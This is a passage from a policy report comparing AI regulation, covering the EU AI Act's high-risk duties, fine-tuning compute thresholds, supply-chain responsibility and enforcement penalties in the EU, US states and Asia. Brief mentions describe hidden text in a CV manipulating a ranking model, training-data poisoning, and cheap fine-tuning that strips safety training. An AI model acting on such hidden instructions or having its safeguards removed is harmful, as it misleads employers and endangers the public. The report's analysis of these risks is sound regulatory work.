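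There is still a case for the requirement. An overseer doesn't need fine judgement about individual applicants to see that a system has started rejecting everyone and pause it. A rejected applicant can also dispute the decision with a named person who has authority. Both benefits are more dependable than a tired reviewer's ability to find the 50 bad recommendations in 1,000.

### Accuracy and security

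The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Providers must state the accuracy level in the instructions, so a buyer can compare two ranking tools if both providers measured the same thing. The Commission is supposed to encourage common benchmarks.

Systems must also cope with errors and resist attack. The Act mentions attacks such as poisoning the training data and crafting inputs that cause the model to make a mistake. For example, hidden text in a CV could push that CV to the top of a ranking. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit feedback loops. Otherwise, a ranking tool that learns from its customers' hiring decisions could reinforce its own errors, because its past rankings influenced those decisions.

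### Who checks compliance

Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets all these requirements, in a procedure called conformity assessment. For every Annex III use except biometrics, the provider does this itself, and no outsider has to examine the system. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that the design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

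| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and other Annex III uses outside biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies EU-approved standards or specifications | The provider or an independent assessor, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | An independent assessor |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, when they need outside assessment | The market surveillance authority, in place of the independent assessor |
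| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law |

The independent assessors are "notified bodies", organisations that a member state has approved for the work. They get access to training and test data, can run their own tests, and can ask for the trained model if nothing else is enough. They can refuse to issue a certificate. A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, and the assessor carries out periodic audits during that time.

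Self-assessment is cheap, and there may not be enough qualified assessors for every hiring tool in Europe. But under self-assessment, a tool may reject applicants before anyone independent examines it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether assessors have the capacity.

A provider that substantially modifies its system needs a new assessment. In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security or to people's lives, an authority can allow the use of a system for a limited time before the assessment is finished.

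### Registration and monitoring after sale

Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database before sale and describe their purpose, basic logic and inputs. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead.

After the sale, the provider collects and reviews evidence of how the system performs. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell its customers where applicable. Serious incidents have their own deadlines, described in the previous section.

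Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need it. The Commission originally had to adopt a compulsory template.

### The postponement

The Omnibus delayed the start of the duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for AI in regulated products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

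The main reason it gives is that the supporting standards were late. A provider that follows an official "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, which is much easier than working out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) traces the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act depends on.

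The Commission first proposed a movable start date for the high-risk duties. According to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the Commission could have brought the duties forward by declaring the standards and guidance ready, with six months' notice for Annex III systems and a year for products. Companies would not have known which date to plan for. The final text has fixed dates, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late again.

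The missing standards are a good reason to delay some duties, especially for biometric systems. Without standards or official specifications to follow, providers of these systems can't choose self-assessment, so they would all have needed outside assessors at once. The argument is weaker for the ranking tool, whose provider will self-assess in any case and hardly needs a European standard to keep logs for six months or write honest instructions. Legislators could have started those simpler duties on time. The Omnibus says that it simplifies the rules without reducing protection, but an applicant whom a badly tested tool rejects in early 2027 has less protection than they would have had under the original timetable. Data protection law and the Act's own bans, including the one on emotion recognition at work, apply in the meantime.

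Besides changing dates, the Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching duties in the AI Act.

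A high-risk system lawfully sold or put into use before the new dates is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, even if they are sold after those dates. A firm that launches its ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore still sell it to new customers in 2032 without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not change the design significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

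Few software firms leave a product unchanged for five years, and replacing the underlying model would be hard to present as a minor change. But the rule gives firms a reason to delay redesigns that might make an old tool fairer.

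## Responsibility along the chain from developer to user

The software firm that sells the ranking tool may depend on work by two other companies. Suppose an AI company trains the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A second company, which specialises in recruitment data, fine-tunes the model on 100,000 old job applications. The software firm builds its tool on the fine-tuned model, and a supermarket chain in Spain uses the tool to choose whom to interview.

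If the tool marks down women who have taken a career break, any of the four companies could be at fault. The original model may have learned the bias from the internet, or the specialist's old applications may reflect past discrimination. The software firm may have given too much weight to gaps in employment, or the supermarket may have ignored the instructions. EU law gives clear duties to three of the four and very few to the specialist. The AI company's duties already apply, while those of the software firm and the supermarket start on 2 December 2027.

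### What the AI company must hand over

The AI company must prepare documentation for companies that want to build on its model and supply it without being asked. According to the European Commission, this covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and input and output formats, and the tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it. It also covers the type and origin of the training data and how the AI company selected it. The list doesn't include how well the model ranks job applicants, which the AI company may never have tested.

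If the specialist's fine-tuning is too small to make it a model provider, it doesn't have to produce these documents for its own version. The software firm could then receive documents that accurately describe the original model but not the fine-tuned version the firm uses.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act partly closes this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The Act leaves the details to the contract, and a small software firm has little power to negotiate with a leading AI company. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but their use would be voluntary.

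Resellers have duties too. If the software firm were Canadian, a French company importing the tool would have to check that the conformity assessment, documentation and CE mark were in place. It could not sell the tool if it had good reason to think the tool broke the rules.

### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible after somebody modifies a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, the line is

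(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

By the earlier formula (6 × parameters × tokens), the specialist would reach this threshold after training the model on 5 trillion tokens, or five billion job applications at roughly 1,000 tokens each. Training on its 100,000 applications takes only 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the model.

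If the specialist doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a lower threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the example model would therefore count as a provider only if it couldn't find out or estimate the original compute.

A specialist above the threshold would need documentation, a copyright policy and a public data summary, but only for its modification. The example model is in the upper tier, so the specialist would also have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines don't expressly limit those duties to the modification. According to an example in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the AI company would remain responsible for its own version.

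Customers often fine-tune a model through an API without holding its weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help decide whether the customer or the original provider made the modification. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under a later AI Office FAQ, operational control of the resulting system also matters. A customer that only uploads data might therefore not count as the modifier.

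The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently exceed the one-third threshold, but expects more to do so as companies use more compute for them.

### How an employer becomes a provider

Article 25 gives three ways for the supermarket to take on a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or logo on the ranking tool. A contract can still leave the duties with the software firm.
- It substantially modifies the tool, for example by retraining it on the chain's past hiring decisions. The change must be one that the original conformity assessment did not plan for, and must affect the tool's compliance or alter its intended purpose.
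- It uses an ordinary AI system, such as a general chatbot, for a high-risk purpose.

An employer could easily do the last of these by accident. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* argues that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its HR department uses ChatGPT to assess a few candidates, even if a person checks the results. A store manager who screens CVs this way could therefore make the supermarket responsible for a conformity assessment. Asking an AI system to find discriminatory wording in a job advert would not have this effect under the Commission's draft guidelines, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises.

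The chatbot's original provider must normally give the new provider documents, technical access, and an account of known limitations and failures. It has no such duty if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

The draft guidelines give chatbot companies another reason to exclude high-risk uses, because a company that markets its system for almost any purpose without excluding them would itself be the provider of a high-risk system. Most chatbot companies would presumably rather ban recruitment in their terms. A supermarket that used the chatbot for recruitment anyway would have all the provider's duties but no right to the documents it needed to fulfil them. It would be much safer for the supermarket to buy a tool built for recruitment.

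### What the employer owes

A supermarket that uses the ranking tool as sold is only a deployer. Its main duties under Article 26 are to appoint competent overseers, follow the instructions, monitor the tool and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If it also uses the tool to rank staff for promotion, it must first inform them and their representatives.

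The supermarket is also responsible for input data it controls. For example, the software firm might never see the supermarket's application form. If the form asks about gaps in employment but leaves no room to explain them, the tool may rank people on incomplete information.

If the supermarket has reason to think the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the authorities and either the software firm or the distributor. The pattern of marking down women after career breaks might also be a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The supermarket would then have to tell the software firm immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

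Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, mainly for public bodies and private companies that provide public services, but also for companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A town council that uses AI to rank job applicants would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary supermarket using the same tool would not.

The council would have to describe how it planned to use the tool and how often, which groups it could affect, what harm they might suffer, who would oversee it and how people could complain. It would send the results to the market surveillance authority before first use. Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act lets the council cross-refer to its data protection impact assessment and requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire for the task.

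This difference is hard to justify from an applicant's point of view, since she loses an interview to a biased ranking either way. The supermarket may still have to do an impact assessment under data protection law, using information from the software firm's instructions.

### Reliefs for smaller firms

Most of the EU's reliefs for small firms simplify compliance without shifting responsibility to anyone else. If the software firm uses the simplified documentation form, for example, it must still meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown notes that the Omnibus extended the existing reliefs for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", the next size up. Article 26 has no exemption for small employers, so a corner shop that used the ranking tool would have broadly the same duties as the supermarket.

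The one-third guideline helps the specialist much more, but it depends on compute rather than company size, so a multinational that lightly fine-tunes a model benefits just as much. The American revenue threshold of $500 million does depend on size, but it helps only companies that train frontier models.

A company can avoid a provider's duties and still have to pay for harm. The Commission's guidelines don't cover liability. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. They would give smaller modifiers simpler compliance options but keep them liable.

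### The same chain in South Korea and the United States

South Korea places most of the duties on the software firm. AI used in recruitment can count as high-impact. If it does, the firm must manage risks, protect users, ensure human supervision, plan how to explain results and keep records of its safety measures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The law also encourages the firm to carry out an impact assessment.

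The explanation plan must cover the system's training data, much of which the AI company and the specialist selected. The Forum's comparison lists no Korean duty on model developers to pass on information about that data.

The supermarket uses the tool but does not sell an AI product or service, so it probably has no duties as an "AI business operator". The software firm must notify "users" in advance, but the user may well be the supermarket. If so, this duty would not ensure that the applicant learned about the tool.

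In the United States, none of the four companies would have duties under the frontier laws, because the model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If the AI company had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it would be covered, but the software firm and the supermarket still would not. CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only model developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power.

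The specialist's position is less certain. Because California counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards its threshold, a company that fine-tuned another company's frontier model could conceivably be a frontier developer. Most such companies earn far less than $500 million, so they would have only the lighter duties.

The American frontier laws don't require the AI company to prepare documents for the software firm, so the firm has to rely on public reports and its contract with the AI company. American employers must still obey discrimination law, and some states and cities have separate rules on AI in hiring.

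| Company in the example | EU AI Act | South Korea | US frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Documents for downstream providers; other model duties, including for systemic risk | No special safety duties below 10^26 FLOP | None below 10^26 FLOP |
| Specialist, light fine-tuning | Written agreement with the software firm from December 2027 | Depends on whether it supplies high-impact AI | None |
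| Software firm | All provider duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Main duties for high-impact AI | None |
| Supermarket | Deployer duties from December 2027 | Probably none | None |

### Those who build the model or those who know its use

The case for putting duties on the AI company rests partly on how many customers it can have. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Hacker and Holweg argue that one developer can usually reduce a risk at its source more cheaply than a thousand customers can separately.

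Customers also know less about the model than the developer does. They may have only API access and no knowledge of its training, so they can weaken a safeguard without noticing. Schwab and colleagues add that every system built on a model inherits its capabilities, but no single application reveals all of them. The software firm, for example, has no reason to check whether the model behind its ranking tool can also help someone make a pathogen.

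But the AI company can't predict every use of its model. It doesn't know what makes a good night-shift worker in Seville, or that the supermarket's application form leaves out half of the relevant facts. If the law held the company responsible for everything its customers did with the model, the company might forbid useful modifications to protect itself.

Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance chatbot that looks up answers in an outdated manual and endangers workers. People testing the model could miss the danger, because they would often check its answers against the same manual. The company that built the system is better placed to choose the right documents.

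I think responsibility should depend on the kind of harm. The AI company should test for dangerous general capabilities because the software firm and the supermarket rarely have the access or expertise to do so. Those two businesses are better placed to find unfair rankings. EU rules broadly divide responsibility this way.

The original developer and the modifier need to cooperate to find out who caused a fault. Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer test the base model on general benchmarks and that the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the developer keeps the original model available, someone can run the same job applications through both versions. If only the fine-tuned version penalizes career breaks, the penalty probably comes from the modifier's data.

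Williams and colleagues think rules for original developers will be necessary, including some to limit dangerous modifications. They would add duties for downstream developers only where those developers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible. The case for regulating downstream developers therefore depends more on laboratory results than on documented harm.

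Most governments have started by regulating deployers and other businesses that use AI, rather than developers. In the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions concern how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities often cannot act until harm has occurred.

### Many modifications below the line

Suppose three companies modify the example model in turn, and each uses 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Each stays below the threshold of 1.2 × 10^25, but together they add 3.0 × 10^25, or 83% of the original training compute. The European Commission's guidelines have no rule for adding the modifications together, so the final model could be very different from the original without any of the three companies becoming a provider.

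It is also unclear what "original model" means for the second and third companies. If it means the version each company received, the threshold rises with every modification, to about 1.5 × 10^25 for the second company and 1.9 × 10^25 for the third.

A similar problem arises just below the upper tier. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. If a single company did all this training, its model would be presumed to have systemic risk. When two companies split it, the first stays below the threshold for that presumption, and the second stays below its one-third threshold of 3 × 10^24.

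Hacker and Holweg describe a test in the Commission's 2025 draft that would have covered this case by making the modifier a provider once the combined total first passed 10^25. The final section on modifiers omits this test. The Commission could still argue that the second company had changed the model significantly, because the one-third threshold is only an indication.

Few companies can afford modifications on this scale, so cheap changes with large effects are the more pressing problem. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. In other experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safeguards by accident.

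They also cite a 2023 study of techniques such as fine-tuning and giving a model tools. Most of these improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For the example model, a fivefold increase would be 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American threshold. Developers now apply many of these techniques themselves before release, so a modifier today may gain less. Some techniques, such as new instructions or access to a document archive, involve no training and so don't count towards the one-third line.

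The gap matters less for the ranking tool, because the software firm must test the finished system whichever company introduced the fault. It matters more when somebody fine-tunes a model on hate speech and releases it as a chatbot, an example from Hacker and Holweg. A chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, and the fine-tuning would fall far below the compute threshold.

The original provider may have some responsibility in that case. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change systemic risk, which implies that the provider should consider smaller ones in its own assessment. The provider can monitor customers who fine-tune through its API, but it has little control over anyone who has downloaded the weights.

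Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a short review of the likely consequences. A modifier would become a provider if either test showed a major change. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually pass the review, while connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might not. The review would catch dangerous changes that use little compute, but modifiers would conduct it themselves and would have an incentive to find no major change.

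A more mechanical fix would be to add up the compute used in successive modifications. This would work only if each company told the next how much it had used, which the guidelines don't currently require of companies whose modifications fall below the threshold.

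## Enforcement powers and penalties

The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw the model from the EU market. California can sue the same developer for up to $1 million per violation, while South Korea's largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). The strength of enforcement also depends on whether a regulator can detect and prove a breach and is willing to act on it.

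### The EU procedure for models

Suppose a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover sells in Europe a GPAI model with systemic risk, and the AI Office suspects that it barely tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The AI Office would probably begin by talking to the company. It regards such "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. The dialogues began in 2025, before the Commission could impose fines.

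If the answers are vague, the Commission can send a formal request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can ask for the company's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state a deadline and the possible fines. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for any errors. If the documents don't show whether the company complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

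The company might then offer to bring in outside biologists and block certain requests. The Commission can make these commitments binding and end the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

If the company doesn't make an acceptable offer, the Commission can tell it to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph describes the powers as an escalating sequence, but the Commission doesn't have to take every step. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand risk reduction, but restriction and recall, which are more drastic, only have to be "necessary and appropriate".

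Before imposing a fine, the European Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 give the company at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and the company can ask for an extension. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other firms' business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file, but the company's own staff cannot.

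To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The amount depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the Commission must also consider any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Urgent orders and time limits

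This procedure could take many months, so the July rules also allow interim measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

A company might challenge such an order in court. The Act's articles on model providers don't include interim measures, and the Commission created this power in a regulation meant to set out procedural details. The company could argue that such a regulation can't add a power the Act doesn't contain. The Commission could reply that its power to withdraw a model would be of little use if it had to wait until harm had occurred.

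The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the day of the breach or, for a continuing breach, the day it ends. A request for information or access, an invitation to a structured dialogue, or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The outer limit is ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a breach ended in December 2026 and the Commission sent its first request in November 2031, it would have until November 2036. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and attempts to collect restart that period.

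### Who can prompt an investigation

If the software firm in the earlier example never receives the documents it needs from the AI company whose model it uses, the firm can complain through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel covers all the duties of model providers, including those on systemic risk. The firm must identify itself and give reasons, and evidence helps support the complaint.

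The Commission keeps complaints confidential, but a small firm might still hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the firm's views before closing the proceedings without a penalty.

Members of the public can't use this channel. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone, but it accepts only complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not about breaches of the rules for models. A biologist who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous advice can write to the AI Office, but has no formal way to complain that the provider failed to assess that risk.

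The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a formal "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the upper tier. An alert needs a simple majority of members, according to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), so at full strength at least 31 must agree. Reaching a majority could be slow if a model is already causing harm.

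Even then, the alert doesn't oblige the European Commission to act. The Commission's *Article 90* page provides only that it "may" use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, which may be more useful when the experts suspect a problem but don't have enough evidence for an alert.

### The AI Office and national authorities

The European Commission alone enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model behind it. It also supervises systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

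If the AI company sold its own tool for ranking job applicants, the AI Office would therefore supervise that tool. When the software firm builds a tool on the AI company's model, a national authority supervises the firm. The Spanish authorities supervise the supermarket whichever tool it uses, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider.

National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when one company built both the system and its underlying model. These include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that banks, police or border agencies provide. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI used by the EU's own institutions.

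If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to step in. The Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, explain why. No similar deadline applies when a downstream provider complains about a model.

The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over systems than over models. When investigating a system, its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices, with police help if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive but can't review whether it is necessary. Officials can enter only premises inside the EU, so these powers are less useful against a developer whose engineers all work elsewhere. The Act gives no equivalent right of entry when the Office is investigating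 a company only as the provider of a model.

For systems, the Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores an order or blocks an inspection. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover, which for the company in the example is

€20 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ €2.7 million per day

After about 219 days, these payments would reach €600 million. The provision is clumsily worded and could almost be read as 5% of *annual* turnover each day, or €1 billion a day, but legislators are very unlikely to have intended this.

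National enforcement started slowly. EU countries had to name their authorities and a single contact point by August 2025, but *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) notes that the Commission's list contained only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026. A company or a rejected job applicant in one of the other 19 countries would have struggled to find out whom to contact, even if that country had people working on AI.

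### Attorneys general in three states

American enforcement is simpler, mainly because the agencies that receive the documents have few powers over the companies that file them. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. A court sets the penalty for each violation according to its seriousness, up to $1 million.

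New York's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Gluck notes that the attorney general can also seek an injunction. An injunction may matter more to a large company than the fine, because a court could order the company to put a missing safeguard in place.

The same law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which resembles a licence requirement. The penalty for a missing or false statement is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, about as much as the company in the example takes in every ten minutes.

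Illinois has the same $1 million and $3 million limits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and also penalises developers that fail to get their yearly audit. The state's emergency management agency runs the reporting system and issues guidance, but only the attorney general can sue. In all three states, people who are harmed can't sue under these penalty provisions and would need to rely on other law.

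The penalties in the California and Illinois acts apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must publish basic release reports and report critical safety incidents, but it could ignore these duties without risking a fine under either act.

None of the three laws lets an agency order a model off the market. If a developer's framework promises to withdraw a model in certain circumstances and the developer doesn't, New York's attorney general could ask a court to enforce the promise. Without such a promise, the attorney general has much less to enforce.

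### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's science ministry can investigate a suspected breach of the AI Basic Act, including at a company's offices, and order the company to stop or correct it. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won (less than €20,000). The ministry can fine a company directly for not telling users about AI or not appointing a required local representative. It can fine a company for breaching the safety duties on the largest models only if the company ignores an order. The grace period described earlier rules out most of these fines until at least January 2027.

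The order to stop is therefore a stronger sanction than the fine. A company could easily pay the maximum fine, but it would find it hard to keep selling to Korean banks and hospitals while openly defying the ministry.

Japan's government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, give the companies involved guidance or advice, and publicise what it finds. This may work reasonably well on a domestic company that wants government contracts and cares about its reputation with officials, but it is a weaker threat to a foreign developer with few Japanese customers.

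China's measures on generative AI set no fines of their own and refer to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. The personal information law allows fines of up to 5% of turnover for serious violations. Where no other law applies, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked. Since providers of most public chatbots must complete a filing before launch, officials can often keep a service off the market without imposing a penalty.

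### What a breach could cost

Under the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the example company, this is

€20 billion × 3% = €600 million

The same maximum applies if the company withholds information, sends misleading answers or refuses access to its model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for these failures, but that figure comes from a different part of the Act.

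Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the maximum fines for breaches involving AI systems. A company that uses AI in a prohibited way can be fined up to 7% of its turnover, which is €1.4 billion for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The maximum is 3% for most other breaches and 1% for misleading the authorities, which is €200 million for the same company.

| Rules | Who enforces them | Strongest measure | Maximum fine for the example company |
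|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The Commission, through the AI Office | Withdrawal or recall of the model | €600 million |
| EU, AI systems | AI Office or national authorities | Withdrawal or recall of the system | €1.4 billion for a banned practice; €600 million for most other breaches |
| California | Attorney general | Civil penalty | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for filings | Court injunction | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
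| Illinois | Attorney general | Civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| South Korea | Science ministry | Order to stop or correct the breach | 30 million won |
| Japan | National government | Guidance and publicity | None |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and other departments | Suspension of the service | Depends on other laws |

The EU treats small companies differently depending on what they sell. A software firm with €10 million in turnover that breaks the rules for high-risk systems faces a fine of at most €300,000, or 3% of turnover, because smaller companies get the lower of the two limits. Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, does not make this exception. A start-up with the same turnover that provides such a model could in theory be fined €15 million, more than its annual turnover. The Commission would be unlikely to impose that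 much, because fines must be proportionate.

The American figures depend on how a court counts violations, and the statutes offer little help. Suppose the example company releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires, and sells it for 90 days. A court could treat this as one decision and therefore one violation. It could also count each day separately. The maximum in California would then be $90 million, and in New York or Illinois

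$1 million + (89 × $3 million) = $268 million

A court could reach a far higher figure by counting every user who received the unsafe model, though a judge would probably find that excessive for a single omission.

If a dollar is treated as equal to a euro for simplicity, California would need to prove 600 violations to match the EU's €600 million, and New York or Illinois would need to prove 201. The Commission could impose the whole amount for one sufficiently serious infringement. However, Article 101 doesn't make clear whether several separate infringements share one 3% limit or each have their own.

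A developer that breaks the same promise in three states could also face three lawsuits. Under the narrowest count of violations, the penalties would total $3 million, which is still 0.015% of the company's turnover. At the signing of the Illinois law, attorney general Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called the law a first step (quoted in Fisher Phillips, *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*).

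### Staff and budgets

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to figures from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36. The difference is small and could come from vacancies or from who counts as a member of the unit.

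Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that that unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 staff combined, and that about 40 more posts should become available during 2027. These may be the same jobs as the 38 that a July 2026 Associated Press report described as part of the new enforcement team. If so, much of that team was not yet in place when enforcement began.

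Even with the new posts, the two units would have around 110 people. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. No regulator has done this job before, so nobody knows the right number, but 36 people can't closely examine every new model from a dozen large developers while also answering complaints and preparing court cases.

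Pay makes recruitment harder. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* (a Swedish report from August 2026) explains that the EU's rigid salary scales compete badly with those of AI companies. In 2025, Transformer found that the AI Office had also lost at least two staff to Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, but it has no power to make developers cooperate. Broadly, Britain has bought more technical expertise than the EU but has less legal authority.

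The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. When the Office finds that an AI system breaks the rules, it can recover the full cost of its investigation from the company, including staff time. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the Office has no financial reason to seek larger ones.

New York makes large developers share the cost of its disclosure programme, and Illinois also collects fees from them, as McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* notes. This is sensible for a small office whose work grows with the industry. SB 53 has no such charge, so California's Office of Emergency Services must staff the work from its ordinary budget.

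### Fines or market access

A fine deters a company only if the expected cost is greater than what the company gains by breaking the rule. If *p* is the chance of a fine, *F* its size and *g* the gain, the condition is

p × F > g

Suppose skipping a month of safety tests would earn the example company an extra €50 million in profit. With a fine of €600 million, a chance of about 8% of being fined is enough to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. With a single $1 million penalty, the company would come out ahead even if it were certain to lose in court. If a court counted 90 daily violations, the chance of being penalized would have to be about 56% in California and 19% in New York or Illinois to make skipping the tests unprofitable.

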